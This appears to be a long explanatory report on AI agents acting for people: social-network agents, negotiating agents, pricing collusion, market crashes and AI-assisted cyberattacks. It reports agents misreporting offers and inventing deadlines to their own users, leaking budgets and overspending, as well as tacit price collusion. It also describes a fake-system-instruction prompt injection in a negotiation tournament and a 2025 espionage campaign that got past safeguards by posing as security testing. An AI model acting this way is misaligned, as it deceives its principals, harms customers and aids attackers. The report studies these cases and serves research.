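Researchers can avoid the problem of authorship by running the agents themselves. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied the effects of personality, model and guardrails by running agents on Moltbook for a week. Each agent had about 400 sessions, scheduled 20 minutes apart, and all followed the same seven-step checklist.

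The agents' first step was to reply to any comments on their posts, so an outsider might have thought they were unusually sociable. The researchers also restarted some sessions by hand after technical problems, occasionally at a different pace. This could make an agent's timing irregular even though no one had dictated what it wrote.

A laboratory experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, which Lai and colleagues summarise, compared AI-only networks with networks of people and AI, using 879 people and 996 calls to GPT-4o. The AI-only networks were creative at first, but their ideas became less varied with each round. The mixed networks stayed creative and produced the most varied ideas overall. This suggests that spam wasn't the only cause of the narrowing on Moltbook, and that people can make a group of agents more interesting, even if they also make it less authentic.

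### What a reader could and could not see

Readers of Moltbook could see what the agents posted, when they posted it and who replied. This was enough to show that most exchanges were shallow, but not to explain why an agent had written something. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) likewise concludes that public traces alone can't show how far an agent's actions were its own. The table shows who could see what after Moltbook repaired its database.

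| Material | Readers | Moltbook | The agent's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts and comments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private messages | No | Yes, if stored unencrypted | Their own agent's |
| Owner's email address | No | Yes | Their own |
| Owner's instruction files | No | No | Their own agent's |
| A request for a particular post | No | No | Yes |

Only an agent's owner could see everything that led to a post, and the owner often had a reason to hide it. The public record also leaves out private messages. Outsiders know of at least 4,060 private conversations only because of a security failure, and a public thread may have continued in one of them.

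Moltbook could have made its agents easier to trace by limiting how many accounts each owner could register and showing which accounts shared an owner. To tell whether a person had asked for a particular post, an investigator would also need a dated copy of the agent's instructions and a log of its owner's prompts, both kept where the owner couldn't edit them.

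## How well do AI agents negotiate for the people they represent?

Negotiations are easier to score than conversations on Moltbook because they end in a price. Researchers have had agents bargain over bicycles, tenancies, job offers and coloured chips, sometimes for real goods. The agents usually reach deals, and in the largest test with real goods, the people they represented mostly found the deals fair. But weaker models get noticeably worse terms, and the people they represent may never find out.

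### What the agent has to get right

An agent that bargains for someone first has to learn what that person wants and the worst price they would accept. It then has to make offers and judge the other side's without crossing that limit or revealing it, and recognise when to settle and when to walk away.

Suppose Ana will sell her bicycle for $40 or more, and Ben will pay up to $80. Ana's gain is the price minus $40, and Ben's is $80 minus the price.

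| Result | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $60 | $20 | $20 |
| Sale at $45 | $5 | $35 |
| Sale at $85 | $45 | −$5 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 |

At any price between $40 and $80, both of them gain, and their gains add up to $40. Above $80, Ben would be better off keeping his money. If the agents fail to agree, the two of them miss out on the whole $40 gain.

Now suppose Ana's agent opens at $50. Ben's agent offers $40, they settle at $45, and Ana keeps only $5 of the $40 between her minimum and Ben's maximum. An agent that opened at $90 and lowered its price slowly might have got her $65. Ana only sees that the bicycle sold for more than her minimum. Ben's agent can just as easily lose his share by mentioning that he would pay up to $80.

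When a negotiation covers several terms, the two sides can increase the total value of the deal by trading one term for another. For example, a tenant who plans to stay for years can offer a long lease in return for lower rent, which suits a landlord who worries about empty months. A good agent has to find such trades as well as secure a share of the gains for the person it represents.

Agents can fail badly at holding a price. Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an agent running a small shop to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

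### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long classifieds market in which its Claude models did all the trading for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

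Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey.

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People rated the deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was close to 4. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service. Among the odd results, one agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

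Anthropic then compared the two models. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

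The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model's advantage averaged about 12 or 13% of the price. Some differences were much larger. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby, and a buyer bargained the price down to $35. As with Ana's agent, most of Haiku's loss came from its low opening price.

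Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the price comparison. The experiment assigned models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have looked better partly because it found better opportunities. The traders were also colleagues, and the sums were small. A market of strangers and companies would give agents more reason to exploit each other.

### Did the losing side notice?

Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked those with Haiku higher. Anthropic concludes that people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage.

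The ranking is weaker evidence for this than the fairness scores. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. People may also have reasonably cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars. But they could compare the results of all four markets, while a real principal would see only one.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Buyers who did this did not pay less, and sellers who did got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews.

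In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, agents swapped books for employees at six offices. Anthropic again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. It also tested how well an agent could predict a person's preferences after a five-minute chat. The person and the agent each ranked the same ten books, and they agreed on which book ranked higher in 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

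### Which styles won at MIT

Unlike Project Deal, a study by MIT researchers kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 253 people to write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In a round-robin tournament, the agents bargained over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. They scored points for the value they claimed, the total value they created with the other side, the impression they left and their speed. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

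Agents with warm instructions reached more deals, and in the tenancy and job scenarios they earned more points overall, although many contestants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Warmth helped mainly by keeping the other side from walking away. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and so many counterparts walked away that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get as much as it could. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may stay even when the other treats it coldly. Since the contestants chose their own styles, those who wrote warm instructions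 may also have written better ones in other ways.

Another strong performer, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for a legitimate command. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its "best and final", and promised that the answers would stay hidden. This would rarely fool a person, but Ben's agent would have replied that he could pay $80. The deal that followed would have looked normal because the price would have been within Ben's limit.

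The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Before making any offers, it worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. People can do this too, but hardly anyone would do it before each of several hundred negotiations.

The tournament's results seem to contradict Project Deal's on whether instructions matter. One likely reason is that the contestants had days to test and refine their instructions, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a preference in a short interview. The MIT agents also ran on an older and much smaller model than Project Deal's.

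### How models compare with people

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player put a different private value on most colours. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, moving it from the first player to the second creates 70 cents of value for them to share. The researchers then ran the same games with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with statistical agents written for this game. These agents used the trades other players accepted or refused to estimate how much those players valued the chips.

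In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62%. Across all versions, Gemini captured 42 to 45% and the statistical agents captured 74 to 80%.

People and GPT-4o had similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and some of their offers would have left them worse off. The statistical agents asked for more than they offered, and other players often refused.

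Each kind of player negotiated only with its own kind. GPT-4o could be generous without losing out because the agents it faced were generous too, and Qian and colleagues warn that tougher counterparts could exploit this habit. People can apparently exploit language models. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which they got better terms from the models through persistence and adversarial prompts. Newer models may be firmer, but an agent's success against copies of itself is poor evidence of how it would do against anyone else.

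### Broken budgets and other bad deals

An agent can do worse than accept a small share of the gain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget it must not exceed.

Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.4% to 11.8%, depending on the model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the list price. Sometimes it was also below the seller's cost, and the only right choice was to walk away. Some agents neither overspent nor walked away, but kept haggling until the 30-round limit.

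A generous budget could also lead a buyer's agent to overpay. Sellers' agents asked what the buyer could spend, many buyers' agents told them despite instructions to avoid it, and some then paid more than the list price. Buyers' agents bargained less when they had more money, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets.

Here too, prices depended on how strong each side's agent was. Buyers with a weak agent paid sellers with a strong agent up to about 2% more than buyers with a strong agent did. Sellers with a weak agent took in 7 to 14% less from buyers with a strong agent. The 7 to 14% is a drop in the price paid, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit. Since the sellers' costs stayed the same, their profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

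The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the better ones went over budget far less often than the worst. But o3, the strongest negotiator of the nine, still overspent 2.7% of the time. If real buyers set budgets like those in the experiment, it would overspend on 27 of every thousand purchases.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People can use AI for only part of a negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help in the chip game. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three ran on the same model, which beat the human average when it played without people. Each of the 243 participants tried all three and could also choose at each turn to play unaided.

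| Help available | Share who preferred it | Share of possible gain their group captured |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62% |
| None | 21% | 54% |

Players liked the adviser best, often because it left them in control, but it barely improved their results. They sent its recommended offers unchanged only 71% of the time. Zhu and colleagues think players filtered out large, lopsided trades that would have benefited both sides when they changed the offers.

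The delegate's advantage is uncertain. It is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the three comparisons (the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10), and the figure for people without help comes from an earlier experiment. In games with delegates, players who made all their own offers also did slightly better than those who used the delegate. If that holds up, the delegate helped the people it traded with at least as much as the person it represented.

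A person can also stay in touch with an agent without choosing its moves. Pan, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), using 11,200 negotiations with eight fairly recent models. In some, a simulated user briefed the agent, answered its questions and had to consent to the final deal. In others, the agent worked alone from a written description of the same preferences.

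When the agent had a user, its side earned 13.7% more on average. About half of that gain came from the briefing at the start. A user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" added nothing. But only one side had a user, and the biggest gains came in zero-sum games, so some of the benefit would probably disappear if both sides had one.

The agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games, according to an AI judge. One agent reported a $48 offer as $52, another claimed to have sent a counteroffer that it never sent, and a third invented a two-minute deadline. The users could not read the exchange between the agents, so they agreed to deals based on these unreliable reports. Pan and colleagues found no link between this behaviour and the payout, so a check on results alone would have missed it.

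### What companies use now

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle large numbers of supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began in 2022 with contract renegotiations that its staff could not have handled one by one. Without an agent, companies would often not negotiate contracts like these at all.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that automated procurement multiplies systematic errors as well as gains. An agent that tends to concede too early will do so with every supplier, whereas a human buyer with the same habit affects only the contracts they handle.

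### Does the deal bind the principal?

The clearest international statement on AI contracting is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. The UN Information Service (2024) describes it as a framework for contracts that involve AI, including contracts between machines. A model law is a template and has no legal force until a state enacts it.

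Under Article 5 of the UNCITRAL text, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who a system's action is attributed to. If they have not, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. That person cannot disown the action merely because the outcome was unexpected.

States can also choose to enact Article 8, which gives the principal a narrow defense. The other side may not rely on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. The buyer of the $900 iPhone would probably have to pay, because a price 10% below list gives a seller no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had agreed to pay $9,000, the seller should have suspected a mistake. The newsroom shop would have a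 better case than the iPhone buyer, because its customers could hardly have believed that the owner expected to give everything away.

The United Nations recognised automated contracting in a 2005 convention, and some countries had done so well before. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Other law determines whether the action is attributable.

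Companies can settle some of these questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms they could use. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the terms as of May 2026.

None of these rules protects a principal from a deal that is merely poor. If Ana's agent sells her bicycle for only $45, the sale still binds her.

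### Judging a deal by its result

The main benefit of a negotiating agent is the time it saves. Project Deal's participants spent less than ten minutes on an interview, and their agents found buyers for things that had been sitting in closets. Anthropic did not run a market in which people bargained for themselves, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals participants would have made on their own. But few people would spend a week haggling over hundreds of items at about $20 each.

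People save that time by not following the negotiation. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that people will never see most exchanges between agents and will learn only the outcome. A principal can tell from the outcome whether the agent kept to its limit, which a spending limit in the payment system could enforce automatically, but not what the other side would have paid. A seller who received $38 for the folding bike could not have known about the $65.

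A person who read their agent's transcript could catch some faults, such as a leaked budget, a fake system instruction or a false report, but reading it would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The transcript may also contain nothing that looks wrong if the agent was honest and polite but its opening offer was too low.

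Comparing agents' results is more revealing. Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage because it ran the same market four times and averaged over hundreds of deals. A retailer with thousands of supplier contracts could similarly give a random share of them to a different agent and compare the prices. Someone buying or selling a single bicycle can only look up what similar bicycles cost, which is a rough guide at best. Those prices would mislead buyers if sellers' agents were tacitly colluding, which keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement.

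## What can go wrong when many agents trade in the same market?

A market can fail even when every agent in it follows its instructions. Sellers' agents can keep prices high without agreeing to do so, and agents that react to one another's trades can turn a modest fall in price into a crash. An overseer who examines a single agent may find nothing wrong with it, because the problem comes from how the agents affect each other.

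### Why a seller might not cut its price

Suppose two shops sell the same phone case, which costs each of them $5. Every week each shop charges either $10 or $8. A hundred customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. The weekly profits are:

| | B charges $10 | B charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $10** | A $250, B $250 | A $0, B $300 |
| **A charges $8** | A $300, B $0 | A $150, B $150 |

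In any single week, A earns more by charging $8, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both charge $8 and earn $150.

But the shops meet again every week. Suppose both charge $10, and B answers any cut by charging $8 from the next week on. If A cuts its price, it gains $50 in the first week and loses $100 in every week after that. Let δ be the value A places today on a dollar of next week's profit. A does better to leave its price alone if

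**250 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 300 + 150δ ÷ (1 − δ)**

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Any business that values next week's dollar at close to a dollar will keep its price up. B doesn't even have to punish forever, since a single week at $8 is enough if δ is at least 1/2.

The same reasoning can raise prices. If both shops charge $8 and A raises its price to $10, A loses its $150 profit that week. If B follows, A earns $100 more every week and recovers the loss within two weeks. B has a reason to follow if A would otherwise go back to $8. The shops can work this out from each other's price tags without exchanging messages.

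### Learning to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can find such a strategy by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge in each situation, such as "both shops charged $10 last week". The entry estimates the profit that price will bring, now and later. Each time the agent tries a price, it updates the entry:

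**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)**

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result changes an estimate. If a price cut keeps leading to weeks at $8, the estimate for cutting falls until the agent stops cutting, even though nothing in its table represents an agreement.

The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for a limited time, then gradually raised them again. This also happened when the sellers had different costs and when the number of sellers changed.

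Other algorithms and markets give different results. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven learning algorithms in a market for identical goods. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at or near the competitive price, but two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. At one price an hour, 100,000 periods would take more than 11 years. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit such algorithms.

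Language models don't need this training, because their training data already includes a great deal about pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the first study of them as pricing agents, found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Harmless-looking changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went, and the agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

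### Would it happen in a real market?

The main objection to these experiments is that their markets are too simple. Most put two identical agents alone in a stable market, whereas real sellers use different software and data and face more competitors. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by changing one condition at a time. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, and saw their own sales and profits but not the formula that set demand. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

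| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

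The objection is partly right, since most differences between sellers cut the price increase by at least half, and having five sellers nearly eliminated it. But a difference in model size hardly reduced it. The agent on the larger model led and the other followed. Three sellers also raised prices more than two did, although they took longer.

In many real markets, a customer can reach only two or three sellers. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. According to Keppo and colleagues, the increase appeared only where all the local competitors had adopted them. The study is the best evidence that the effect can occur outside a simulation, though the algorithms were not language models and the study did not assign them to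 stations at random.

Real sellers may also be less varied than the objection assumes, because a few companies supply most of the leading models. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* analyses a mathematical model of two sellers who take advice from the same AI, whose developer periodically retrains it on the results. If the AI follows its learned tendencies consistently enough, prices can end up high. Making an AI more reliable could therefore unintentionally raise prices.

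The way a firm sets up its agent can affect prices too. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high if they chose a new price every period after seeing the full price history, including the rival's prices. Other agents received summaries of their own profits and assigned probabilities to different prices, which a program used for the next 25 periods. When these agents faced copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while another sold just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win back customers. Prices kept changing but stayed above cost, so an inspector who looked only for identical, stable prices would have missed the pattern.

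### Why supervision may not catch it

Agents that discuss prices leave evidence. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agents with an optional chat channel openly agreed on minimum prices, although their instructions said only to maximise profit. Anyone reading the chat could have caught them, but tacit collusion leaves no messages to read.

Reading an agent's written reasoning may help detect collusion, but *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found across nine models that it is not enough. Avoiding a price war is also an ordinary business reason, so a reviewer could reasonably approve it.

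Requiring human approval would not necessarily help either. Some commercial systems let an agent prepare a price change for a person to approve. A manager who sees a proposal to match a competitor's increase has little reason to refuse, especially if the last increase raised profits. The agent's principal benefits from the high price, while customers pay for it. In the bad bargains in Project Deal, by contrast, the agent's own principal lost money and so had a reason to look for the fault.

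### The crash of 6 May 2010

A feedback loop between trading programs can cause damage within minutes. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. The crash temporarily erased roughly $1 trillion in share value.

It began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated jointly and published their findings that September. The CFTC's website lists them under the heading *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Times are US Eastern.

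| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund manager starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms, which had bought some of the contracts, start selling them. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, often with one another, but end up with only about 200 more than they had. |
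| 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 points in about half a second, including six points in five thousandths of a second. The exchange's software pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling. Some trade for a penny, others for $100,000. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

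The selling program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 900. If high-speed firms then passed contracts back and forth until that minute's volume reached 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500, although no new buyers had arrived. Stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, made the final drop worse.

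Two sellers drew attention after the crash, but neither could have caused such a fall without the other programs' reactions. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that regulators had highlighted one firm whose E-mini trades between 2:32 and 2:51 pm were all sales. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

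The five-second pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem. If it worked, it did so by interrupting the chain of automatic sales and giving buyers' orders time to arrive. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, credited the pause and urged regulators to require similar ones in the share markets, which had no uniform version. CME had an interest in defending its own system, and one recovery doesn't prove that the pause worked. Still, E-minis started to recover within seconds, while many shares without such a pause had their worst trades later.

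### Circuit breakers before and after the crash

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a set limit is crossed. US exchanges introduced them for the whole share market after the crash of October 1987. By 2010 the first limit was a 10% fall in the Dow, but it did not apply after 2:30 pm. At 2:45 pm on 6 May, only a 20% fall would have stopped trading, but the Dow fell by less than 10%.

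Within weeks, regulators began introducing pauses for individual shares. They later replaced these with moving price bands, outside which a share cannot trade, and lowered the threshold for the first market-wide pause to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. Falls of that size stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Unlike a five-second pause, a 15-minute one gives people time to read the news and reconsider their orders.

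A circuit breaker also stops people who have good reasons to trade, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. Because it responds to price changes rather than their causes, it can miss a fault that doesn't move the measured price far enough.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US broker, bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered while staff were at their desks working on the problem. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by its regulator, the SEC, traces the fault to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old program on, so the signal started the old program again on that server.

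The old program split customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count and had not retested the program. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, the program kept trading without a limit.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error. The emails named the old program, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

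Knight's staff then misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million.

Knight had information and staff to act on it. The staff did not understand the fault, but they didn't need to in order to disconnect the system. The SEC concluded that Knight needed automatic limits on its orders and clear guidance on when to disconnect the system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

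The fault was Knight's alone, but it affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

### A simulated market of buyers and businesses

Shares trade through standard orders, but general-purpose agents can search, ask questions and compare offers in ordinary language. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market of such agents with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant meal or a building contractor, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. A purchase had no value to the customer unless it met all of their requirements.

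GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the agents received the three best matches for each customer. Agents that searched for themselves did worse. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

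Every model chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but GPT-4.1, when choosing contractors, took the first offer less than five times as often as the third (60% against 13%). Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but in a real market a slower business might offer a better price, and these agents would often not consider it.

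A bias like this would also discourage human oversight. A business that had a person check each offer would lose sales to one whose agent answered immediately, even if the checked offers were better.

The researchers also planted fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors and prompt injections in business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often diverted all payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may resist better, but if many buyers use the same vulnerable model, one false listing can mislead all of them.

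The businesses in the simulation were invented and did not learn from earlier sales, so the simulation can't show whether sellers would have raced to answer first or learned to keep prices high.

### From trading algorithms to general-purpose agents

The feedback behind the 2010 crash could occur in ordinary shopping. Reid and colleagues imagine agents that watch energy or insurance prices and switch people to the cheapest provider. When one company cuts its price slightly, many customers join at once. The company raises its price to cope, so the agents move them all to the next company, which then does the same. Each switch saves a customer money at the time, but no company can plan for its costs.

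These cycles would probably be slower than those on a stock exchange, because a language model takes time to answer, each answer costs money, and goods have to reach the buyer. People would have longer to react, but a slow cycle is easier to mistake for normal business. The cycles would speed up if a model only set the strategy and a simple program carried it out, as in one of Bichler and colleagues' set-ups.

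The biggest difference is that a stock exchange has an operator that records every order in a common format and can halt all trading at once. After the 2010 crash, exchanges also cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from their earlier level. An online marketplace could do much of this for its own sellers. Nobody can do it across the open internet, just as nobody could halt both sides' systems in a military crisis. If one marketplace paused trading during a wave of switching, the buyers' agents could carry on at another.

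## How much of a cyberattack can AI agents carry out on their own?

AI agents can now take over a well-protected test network without human help. In the best-documented real campaign, from 2025, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Agents have also broken into real systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and in one case the government that owned the system learned of it nearly three months later.

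### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a break-in to a computer network. The attacker chooses a target, surveys its systems and finds a weakness to get in through. Once inside, the attacker usually gathers login details that give access to more of the network, then copies data or causes damage.

Software has carried out parts of cyberattacks for decades. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread without human help, but they only repeat the method their author gave them. People had to interpret survey results, decide what to try and think again when it failed. The table shows how much of that work agents did in the 2025 campaign and in a December 2026 test.

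| Stage | Before AI agents | 2025 campaign | December 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People | People | People |
| Surveying its systems | People with scanning tools | Agent | Agent |
| Getting in | People with tools | Agent, once a person approved | Agent, with a head start |
| Moving through the network | People with tools | Agent, once a person approved the use of stolen logins | Agent |
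| Taking data | People with tools | Agent, with a person deciding what to take | Not tested |

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of break-ins.

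Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of activity, which peaked at several operations a second, far faster than a person could type instructions. The estimate measures effort, not how much each decision mattered. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking in, the use of stolen logins, and the choice of which data to take.

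The approvals didn't take long. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. A database theft took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. If shorter reviews went with shorter runs, the operator contributed only about 3 to 5% of the working time. In attacks Anthropic had identified three months earlier, people still directed the operation throughout.

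Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. A reviewer who examined one request at a time would probably have approved most of them. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them. Outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% estimate because only Anthropic could see the group's requests.

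### April 2026: a weakly defended network

Researchers can measure an agent's abilities more directly on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

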